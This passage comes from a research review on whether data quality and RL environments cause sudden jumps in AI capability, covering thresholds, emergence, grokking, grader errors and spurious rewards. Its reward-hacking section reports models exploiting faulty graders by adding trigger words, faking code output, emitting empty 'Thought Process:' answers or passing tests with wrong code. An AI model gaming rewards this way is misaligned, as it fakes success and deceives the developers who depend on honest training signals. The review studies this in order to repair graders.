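In their mathematical model, as in Mohri and colleagues' model with a limited number of slots, a rare feature survives only if it outweighs the weakest common one. A developer can therefore cross the threshold by enlarging the model or, perhaps more cheaply, by making the rare task more frequent.

### Procedures and real facts

The threshold also appears when models learn procedures, not just when they memorise facts. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. They mixed the collection into ordinary web text and saw similar abrupt changes when they varied either the mixing ratio or the model size. One model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible problems, so it had learned a procedure.

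In another test, a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy at finding the largest of 30 numbers after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of 10^60 possible ones. But both procedures are simple and every example had a similar format, so these tests show little about thresholds in more open-ended reasoning.

To test real facts, the researchers used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and roughly estimated how often each fact appears online from the monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page. For each model, they found how popular a fact had to be before the model answered at least 60% of such questions correctly. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law as models grew.

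The relationship is loose. Using it in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size gave 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Page views are also only a proxy for frequency in the training data. Still, the direction of the result fits the theory and suggests that large models have already crossed the thresholds for most common facts.

### Small changes in data with large effects

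Since the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, a developer can teach a model more facts by removing some from the training data. With a mixing ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when it trained on all 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues then kept a random sample of the biographies and repeated each one more often, so that biographies still made up a fifth of the training tokens.

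| Biographies kept | Recall, out of the facts in all 1.28 million |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Cutting the sample from 800,000 to 720,000 biographies raised recall more than thirtyfold. The model trained on all the biographies still recalled almost nothing after four times as much training, so discarding nearly half of them had a compute multiplier of more than 4x for this one skill. The average score on five general tests was 56.3%, compared with 57.4% for a model trained on no biographies.

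These figures also test the formula. At a ratio of 0.2, the threshold lies between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies. From this, the formula predicts a threshold ratio of about 0.3 for all 1.28 million, which matches the jump between 0.3 and 0.4 in the main experiment. The formula is less accurate across model sizes. Starting from the 70-million-parameter model, it predicts that the larger model should have begun to learn its 1.28 million biographies at a ratio of roughly 0.12 to 0.15. The mismatch may be partly because the larger model had seen each biography far fewer times, but quadrupling its training at a ratio of 0.2 did not help.

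The other remedy is to state the same facts in fewer words. Gu and colleagues tested this on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each. They added short lines giving only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall mixing ratio at 0.1. When the added lines totaled a tenth of the original collection's length, the model learned four times as many facts. At three tenths, it learned 20 times as many. The benefit came from fitting more mentions of each fact into the same number of tokens, whereas most rewriting pipelines aim for clearer or more useful text.

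Filtering unrelated junk could have a similar effect. If biographies make up 30% of a collection, removing a quarter of the collection, all of it other text, raises their share to 40%. In the main experiment, the model recalled almost nothing from the biographies at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share. An ordinary improvement in data can therefore let a developer's model learn a whole subject if the data was just below a threshold.

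Thresholds also make small trials less reliable. A developer who tests a specialised source on a small model may see no benefit and drop it, even though a larger model would learn it easily. If many developers made this mistake with the same source, someone who tried it again on a large model could get a surprising gain. However, *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that different mixtures of a general web collection and a knowledge-rich one ranked in nearly the same order for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Small trials therefore seem to be a fair guide to broad sources, though not necessarily to narrow ones.

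### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about abrupt gains in language models before these experiments. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If such abilities are common, the next model could have skills its developer did not expect.

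*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) objected that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured these abilities. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. As the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, its score on whole answers seems to jump, going from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

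The objection doesn't explain away the biography results, because Gu and colleagues also saw the transition in the model's loss, which is a continuous measure rather than a count of exact answers. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), the choice of measurement accounts for some reported cases of emergence but not all.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached about 2.2, then rose gradually. On the two exam tests, the probability that the model gave to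 the correct choice showed the same threshold.

Other jumps are due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training many times with different random starting values. In one experiment, they reset the last layer of a 500-million-parameter model and retrained the model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times at each mixing ratio.

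With 5% exam questions in the training data, most models failed even to answer in the right format. With 10%, some failed and others succeeded, with few in between, and their losses also fell into two groups. Above 20%, all scored at roughly chance level or better. Each run clearly succeeded or failed, but the probability of success rose gradually. A developer who trains one model at each size will see a jump whenever a model succeeds after the next smaller one failed.

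Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside models of up to 410 million parameters as they learn simple tasks, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A model's success at a task rose abruptly when the model learned an attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on. Copying the pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump let that version do much of the task too. The jumps came at different points in different training runs and, on average, came earlier in larger models.

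### Grokking and the amount of data

Abrupt learning can also depend on the total amount of data. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) links this delay to a critical amount of data, the smallest amount that determines the underlying pattern. As the data set shrinks towards that amount, the training needed to solve new examples grows without limit.

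*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes a model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The model memorised its training examples within 500 steps. Below a critical amount of data, it never learned to solve new problems. Just above that amount, it learned to solve them after about 3,500 steps, and with plenty of data it took only 500.

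Cleaning data could push a model past such a threshold. By the earlier formula for random errors in two-way labels, 1,000 examples with 10% of the labels wrong are worth 640 clean ones. If errors have the same effect here and the critical amount is 700 clean examples, correcting the labels would take the model from memorising to solving new problems, with a data multiplier of only 1.6x.

There may be other ways to get past the critical amount. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that a model could learn the general pattern from less data if it was trained to imitate a model that had already learned it. One success could therefore reduce the data needed for later ones.

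Most of this evidence comes from small arithmetic problems. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of the delay in pretraining, where accuracy on grammar examples from the training data rose before accuracy on new ones. On most of the data sets, the smallest model (35 million parameters) reached 80% accuracy on the new examples sooner than one with 130 million. This delay is evidence that models can learn general rules after memorising examples, but not that their overall ability suddenly improves.

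### Adding up many thresholds

A model needs an enormous number of facts and skills. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each with its own threshold, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range of effective compute. A method that multiplies effective compute by k then unlocks

1,000 × ln(k) / ln(1,000) skills

A multiplier of k = 1.5 unlocks 59 skills, and k = 4 unlocks about 200. If effective compute normally grows 16x a year, ordinary progress unlocks 33 skills a month, so the first method saves just under two months and the second saves six. These savings match the earlier conversion of multipliers into months, so the thresholds add nothing to the overall gain, even though each skill appears abruptly.

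Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use the same idea to explain why loss follows a power law. They assume that a model learns separate skills in order from most to least often useful, and that the frequency of the nth skill is proportional to 1/n^(α+1). Learning a skill reduces the loss by a fixed amount whenever that skill is needed. After n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of the frequencies of the skills not yet learned, which is approximately proportional to n^(−α).

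They tested this with 500 small logic puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. A network learned each puzzle abruptly, but its average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language models, where loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one. This would make sense if predicting a token usually draws on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for abrupt changes during training by grouping examples on which a model improved at the same time and in the same way. They found many that the average loss had hidden, such as when a model learning to add became able to carry a digit.

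The model of Michaud and colleagues also gives an estimate of what a better filter would do. Suppose that half of a collection is pure junk, that the filter removes all of it, and that there is enough good text to replace it. Every useful skill then appears twice as often. If a skill needs a fixed number of examples, the number of skills learned rises by a factor of 2^(1/(α+1)), which is a 72% increase when α = 0.283. The avoidable loss falls by only 14%, because the new skills are the rarer ones. Training on twice as much of the old mixture would have had the same effect.

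Total loss also seems to change smoothly in experiments with natural mixtures. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that different sources share basic skills but compete for the model's capacity to learn specialised ones. Some skills are much more common than others within each source, so the model learns a few more at a time as the source's share rises. They fitted formulas based on this idea to 1-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 sources, such as code and encyclopedia articles. On mixtures left out of the fitting, the predicted losses were wrong by only 1.5% to 2.1% on average. The competition for capacity that produced a threshold in the biography experiment therefore seems to produce smooth changes when the sources are varied.

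### What could line the thresholds up

The total jumps only if many thresholds fall close together. They did in the biography experiment because every invented person appeared equally often. Real sources are less uniform. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia mixes simple facts with complex explanations, which differ in difficulty and probably have different thresholds. A mixture containing Wikipedia may therefore show no clear transition. Abrupt gains are more plausible for uniform collections, such as a company's product records or a database of chemical compounds.

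A more general jump could happen if many skills depended on one the model had not yet learned. The common threshold Du and colleagues found is a possible example, although two of their four tests were the same word problems in different languages, and the other two were multiple-choice exams. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes another possible example in BERT, an older language model. In the normal version, predictions from short and long stretches of text all improved at about the same time. When the researchers suppressed an internal structure for handling grammar, the improvements came one after another. But they had saved the normal model less often at that stage of training, which may have made its improvements look more simultaneous than they were.

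Knowing which text to trust would be a shared skill of this kind, so a model that acquired it abruptly might cross its thresholds in medicine, history and engineering together. Du and colleagues' result suggests a more modest outcome, since scores rose only gradually after models passed the shared threshold. A model that had learned to judge sources would still need enough capacity and enough examples to learn each subject, and it would still learn the rarest facts last.

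## Poor tasks and faulty rewards in reinforcement learning

A model can't learn from a practice task until it sometimes succeeds at it, so reinforcement learning (RL) also has thresholds. A faulty grader can make a model worse at the skill it is practising. Some people believe that AI companies have done most of their RL on poor tasks, and that good ones would cause a jump in capability.

### How a practice task produces a training signal

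Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in January 2026. They report that one environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, can hold hundreds of tasks, each with its own grader. A task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and its grader would compare the result with a reference solution.

Researchers often turn the grades into a training signal with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt then has an advantage:

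advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in four passes, its advantage is +1.7 and each failure's is −0.6. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A task can therefore be useless even with a perfect grader. If the model solves a task with probability s, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a pass and a fail is

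1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

With 64 attempts, that chance is 73% for a task the model solves 2% of the time, but only 6% for one it solves 0.1% or 99.9% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%.

Large gaps in difficulty between tasks can also stall training. According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis, a model that has mastered one level of difficulty can go a long time with almost no reward if the next level is much harder, and then improve abruptly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments on programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. Adding tasks of intermediate difficulty might get a stalled model improving again. The gain could be sudden, but it would be confined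 to one family of tasks.

Tasks can also be too narrow or badly made. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't carry over as well to other abilities. A researcher complained that many environments are buggy copies of websites and are useless for training.

### What random grading errors cost

Let p be the share of wrong attempts that a grader passes, and q the share of correct attempts that it fails. If the true reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

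p + (1 − p − q) × true reward

If p is 10% and q is 20%, correct attempts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The grading errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.7, but correct attempts still earn more, so training pushes the model in the right direction. This holds as long as p + q is below 1. At exactly 1, the grades carry no information, and above 1, wrong attempts earn more on average than correct ones.

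Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how fast a model improves under GRPO. If a share s of its attempts is correct, the speed is proportional to

(1 − p − q) × s² × (1 − s)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader gives. The table applies this equation to two graders whose errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, appear in a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*. It assumes that the errors are random.

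| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | 1 − p − q | Learning speed at 50% success, perfect grader = 100% | Learning speed at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 90% | 95% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 51% | 11% |

False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. When only 1% of attempts are correct, the language model grader rewards about 40 wrong attempts for every correct one. Replacing it with a perfect grader would make early learning about nine times faster. This advantage shrinks as the model being trained improves. If that model succeeds half the time, a perfect grader only doubles the speed of learning.

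According to the equation, random errors slow learning but don't lower the level a model eventually reaches. But developers have limited budgets, so they may have to stop training before a model reaches that level. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments with p + q = 0.7, accuracy at the end of training was 20.8% with a clean grader, 16.0% when most errors were false fails, and 14.6% when most were false passes.

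Smaller error rates can be almost harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on simple Python problems and reversed all the grades in randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the model's score by less than 1 percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. The estimate for 20% is uncertain, ranging from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors that affected single attempts did more harm than errors that affected whole groups. Under the squared penalty for random label errors, a gap of 0.7 means a developer needs about twice as many attempts to get an equally clear signal.

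### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answers in a grader's answer key are harder to overcome. Suppose the key's answer to a question is the same mistake the model tends to make. Every correct attempt then fails, so q is 100% for that question, and 1 − p − q is negative if any wrong attempt passes. Training makes the mistake more likely, even if the grader is right on most other questions.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on answer keys that consisted entirely of a model's own wrong answers. It did 8% to 10% worse than a model trained on correct keys. The gap was 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong, and it grew steadily as that share rose. Several newer RL algorithms, including some designed to correct for noise, did no better than plain GRPO.

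Their other experiment used data closer to what developers buy. The task was to turn questions into database queries, and the researchers checked 600 examples from a widely used collection. They found errors in 372 (62%) and corrected each one by hand. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The gain from correcting the errors is worthwhile but fairly modest, given that most of the answers were wrong.

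### Errors that a model can exploit

A model can learn to cause false passes only if they depend on something in its answer rather than occurring at random. Researchers call this learned behavior reward hacking.

Suppose a grader is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain that word. The grader looks excellent at first because its false-pass rate is only 1%, but training makes the word more common because answers containing it always pass. Once every answer contains the word, the pass rate p is 100%, all attempts in a group get the same reward, and the model stops learning.

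*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A model trained with a clean grader reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. When the grader also passed any response containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model put the word in front of working that was still mostly sound. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing imitation computer code and making up its output instead of doing the sum.

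Systematic false fails did much less harm. The model learned to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejected, then kept improving. Gupta and Joshi describe one case in which the grader rejected correct answers written in English, so the model switched to Chinese.

Real graders also have exploitable faults. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". In a separate audit, an automated attacker found wrong code that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs. But a model doesn't always find such faults. Incomplete tests for simple Python problems raised one model's training reward by about 8 points without changing its accuracy on better tests.

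Fixing an exploitable grader can therefore turn a failed training run into a successful one. The repair can also be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Developers have good reason to make such repairs early, so known, easily fixed faults are unlikely to build up in large numbers, though unnoticed ones could. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

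### The argument that good environments will bring a jump

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that the lack of good RL environments is the main obstacle to further progress. Developers had mostly rewarded coding models for passing simple tests, so the models didn't learn to build software that stays secure and reliable in use. The essay compares GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, which took more compute to train but could only play Go, because that was all it had practised. The authors wanted experts to spend months designing realistic environments. Their company, Mechanize, was hiring engineers for this work, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

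One argument for a sudden jump is that companies increased the compute they spent on RL very quickly and could not find enough decent environments to keep up. On this view, the results so far are little guide to what RL can do. Once companies get good environments, which could happen fast, all that compute will be used well and capability will jump.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to this argument in a September 2025 post for Redwood Research. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend includes them. Steady trends in AI are the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can seem likely to break the trend to the people working on it. Further advances of that size are needed just to stay on the trend, and he would expect progress to slow if none were in sight.

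One objection is that companies may have neglected the quality of environments until recently, in which case past progress is a poor guide to how much improving them can contribute. Greenblatt answers that companies must take the extra effort from other work. They are always moving people and money between projects, and the work they give up is usually not much less valuable.

This answer depends on how much more a team would gain from better environments than from its old project. Suppose the old project would give a compute multiplier of 1.3x and better environments would give 1.5x. Switching would then gain only a factor of 1.15, or less than three weeks of progress if effective compute normally grows 16x a year. If better environments gave a multiplier of 16x instead, switching would gain a factor of about 12, or about 11 months of progress. Greenblatt concedes that a gap this large would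 produce above-trend progress, but sees little public evidence for one.

His answer resembles the idea that share prices already reflect everything investors know. His answer is weaker where companies can't act on what they know. A company with few skilled people and little time to test ideas could leave a much better option unused for a year or more. When the company adopted it, the gain would be larger than expected from the trend.

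Greenblatt also considers whether companies have been botching their largest training runs, with poor environments as one symptom. He finds it hard to imagine that fixing the mistakes would give more than a 4x multiplier, or about half a year of progress, because a company could always train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. He also considers whether OpenAI found a much better way to check answers and used it to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He guesses that this would add less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance.

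He thinks AI systems that build their own environments could speed up progress, but he expects them to help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone.

He concedes that he expects better environments to account for a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, and that RL and reasoning models probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025. He also concedes that a breakthrough in making environments could still break the trend, though he counts only about two such breaks in 20 years. METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic, but that finding does not show how much of the increase came from better environments.

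### What money can buy

Greenblatt's spending estimates explain why he expects environments to improve a lot. In 2025, OpenAI was spending perhaps $30 billion a year and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of a budget of $20 billion is $1 billion, which would buy:

| Price of each environment | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $100, or about an hour of an engineer's time | 10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million |
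| $10,000 | 100,000 |

He also compares the price with the cost of using an environment. A long attempt at a hard software task might cost $0.10 to $1 in compute, and a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A company could reasonably spend a similar amount on making the task good, especially if it can use the task in several training runs.

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave higher prices, mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Barber and Denain also quote an estimate from Mechanize that a developer spends around $2,400 on compute for each task, so cheap tasks can cost more overall if they are much more likely to be useless. If half of all $200 tasks are useless, each useful one costs $5,200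 including compute, compared with $4,400 for a $2,000 task that always works.

One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck", and money did not hold most builders back. Finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard, and some contractors might hand the work to a language model. The interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important mark of quality and takes many rounds of testing to achieve.

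These answers partly support both sides. Many environments were still bad in early 2026, more than a year into the expansion of RL, so there was still a lot to gain from better ones. But if the limit is how many people can check tasks properly, the supply of good tasks will grow only as fast as companies can hire and organise those people. Many vendors also sell the same tasks to several developers, since exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. That makes one developer less likely to suddenly pull far ahead.

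### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that models sometimes improve even when the rewards contain no information, which would be surprising if poor rewards held models back. They used five different reward rules to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters that initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
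|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the reward was random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct grading did. One explanation is that training brought out an ability the model already had. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right more often than those without code. With every kind of reward, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% or more, at least at first. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

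Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of a limit in GRPO called clipping. In each round of training, clipping stops a token's probability from rising by more than a fixed percentage of its current value. Under a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

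Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly failed to improve with spurious rewards, and some got worse. Even for the Qwen model, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam written after the model's training data ended.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered the simpler explanation that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a newer test, the Qwen model's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Performance on these improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall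 of memorised answers to particular layers of the Qwen models.

Other parts of the result also look weaker on inspection. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in Shao and colleagues' data were correct. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with better reasoning. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability.

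Memorisation may not fully explain these results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in some Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model, and calculated that the direct effect of clipping is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. One version, saved soon after the developers switched to more selective training text, gained an average of 26.8 points on synthetic school mathematics. Four of its eight runs produced most of that gain, and other versions from the same stage had average changes as low as −11.8 points. If this is a hidden ability, it appears abruptly during training, but random rewards do not reliably bring it out.

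### Drawing out abilities or adding them

The larger dispute is about whether RL with correct rewards teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL by giving them many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

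1 − (1 − s)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries will almost always fail if it gets one try, but it has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. RL might raise the success rate per try from 2% to 80% on this problem while lowering it from 1% to zero on another. The model's average score on a single try would go up, but it could no longer solve the second problem.

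Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them when given enough tries, by about 9 points at 128 tries in one test of a 32-billion-parameter model. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's successful answers to 25 of the hardest problems in one set and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

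Rad and colleagues' equation also implies that RL can't strengthen a solution the model never produces, because the speed of learning is zero when s is zero. In practice, though, a model may gain a new skill by combining steps it can already do separately, and practice on easier tasks can raise s above zero on harder ones.

Later experiments suggest that data quality affects the outcome. In Zhu and Kang's study, a model trained on correct answers solved more problems than the original model, even when both had many tries, while one trained on wrong answers solved fewer. Wu and colleagues also found that correct rewards raised a model's performance above its original ceiling on their new arithmetic problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* concludes that models can discover new procedures through RL after a long period with little reward, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning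 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can extend a model's reasoning. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore result partly from the tasks and training methods used at the time.

Training can very quickly bring out abilities that a model already has. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scores rose significantly within 50 training steps. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with every one, the original model solved many more problems in 256 tries than the trained model solved in one. A method that closed this gap would greatly improve the model's performance without giving it any new knowledge.

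But that kind of gain can happen only once for each ability. Shao and colleagues found that nearly every reward produced very little improvement in models that had already been through RL. Developers of leading models have since done far more RL, so they have probably drawn out much of the ability that was easy to reach in mathematics and programming. More is likely to remain in work that is hard to grade, such as legal argument or the design of maintainable software. A better way to grade one of these could quickly improve models at it, but a grader for legal arguments could not be used to check whether software is easy to maintain.

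## How much past progress came from better data, and how often progress has jumped

Between 2019 and 2025, the public collections of web text that researchers use for pretraining became much larger and better filtered. If better use of poor data tends to cause jumps in capability, those years should contain some. The experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026 measured how much small models had gained from the newer text and how much they had gained from better model designs and training methods.

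### Old and new text, old and new recipes

For each year, the researchers chose one public text collection and one public recipe, meaning a model design and its training settings. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which was much larger and used more sophisticated filtering. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The researchers trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and trained models at other budgets up to 10^19 FLOP to work out the compute multipliers.

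| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years | Months of progress at 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.51x | 12.0x | 10.8 |
| Recipe only | 1.24x | 3.7x | 5.7 |
| Both | 1.57x | about 15x | 11.7 |

By this measure, six years of work on public web text was worth less than 11 months of progress at today's pace.

The researchers divide 12.0 by 3.7 to estimate that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models. But multipliers compound, so it is fairer to compare their logarithms, as the conversion into months does. On that basis, data contributed 1.9 times as much as models.

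Even this is uncertain, because the two gains overlapped. If they had been independent, the 2025 recipe and the 2025 text would together have given a 44x gain, but the measured rate of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x. A developer who already had the new text gained just 1.25x from the new recipe, and one who already had the new recipe gained 4x from the new text. Data's share of the combined gain is therefore somewhere between half and nine tenths, depending on which improvement one counts first.

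The researchers nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They could explain 88% of the variation in scores by assuming that each collection and each recipe contributes a fixed number of benchmark points. Gains can add up when measured in points but overlap when measured as compute multipliers, because scores don't rise evenly with compute.

The gains from data didn't come evenly either. Newer text was generally better, but the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources for variety, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in the kind of English found on web pages, and the researchers suspect that many of the Pile's tokens helped little with those. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger training runs because it contains far more text.

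A developer tracking benchmarks from one collection to the next would have seen scores fall and then rise sharply, with part of the rise only making up for the fall. The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the Pile's multiplier, and training with one of their recipes was unstable on that dataset. A test of legal or medical knowledge might have shown a gain instead of a fall.

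### How far the experiment can be trusted

The largest compute budget, 10^19 FLOP, is 50 million times smaller than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Mohri and colleagues give for today's largest pretraining runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has enough text for that, though a frontier developer limited to it would use it up almost immediately. The experiment could therefore measure the benefit of better text but not of more text.

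Other limits of the experiment could make the data gains look too large. Filters seem to matter less for big models, and newer filters often favour text that resembles benchmark questions. The experiment also understates the gains from better recipes. Many advances in model design stop large runs from failing, or let a developer spread the work across many thousands of chips, but don't save compute in small runs. The researchers think these advances were the main contribution of model research over the period.

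They ran each of the 49 combinations only once, although they used at least three runs for each point on the curves behind the multipliers. They also set the learning rate with a formula instead of searching for the best value every time.

Most of the collections were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl. Developers can keep finding better selections, but the archive holds a finite amount of useful text, so this source of progress will eventually slow. The experiment left out rewritten text, RL environments and material from paid experts, which are the kinds of data developers can still make more of.

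### The case that most algorithmic progress is data progress

Beren Millidge had already proposed a similar test. Forecasters often split AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In a blog post, Millidge argues that much of this "algorithmic progress" is really better data. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and much better-targeted training data.

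The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ in more than data quality. A controlled test would train a new model on old data, and developers have little reason to spend money on that. Millidge thinks data gets too little credit because nobody seems to have trained a model the size of GPT-4 on data like GPT-3's, so people attribute the whole improvement to scale. Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies.

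Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores over the 20th century. Developers have trained newer models on huge numbers of questions like those in the tests. Llama 2 may still be better at things nobody measures, such as reproducing details from obscure 2008 forum posts.

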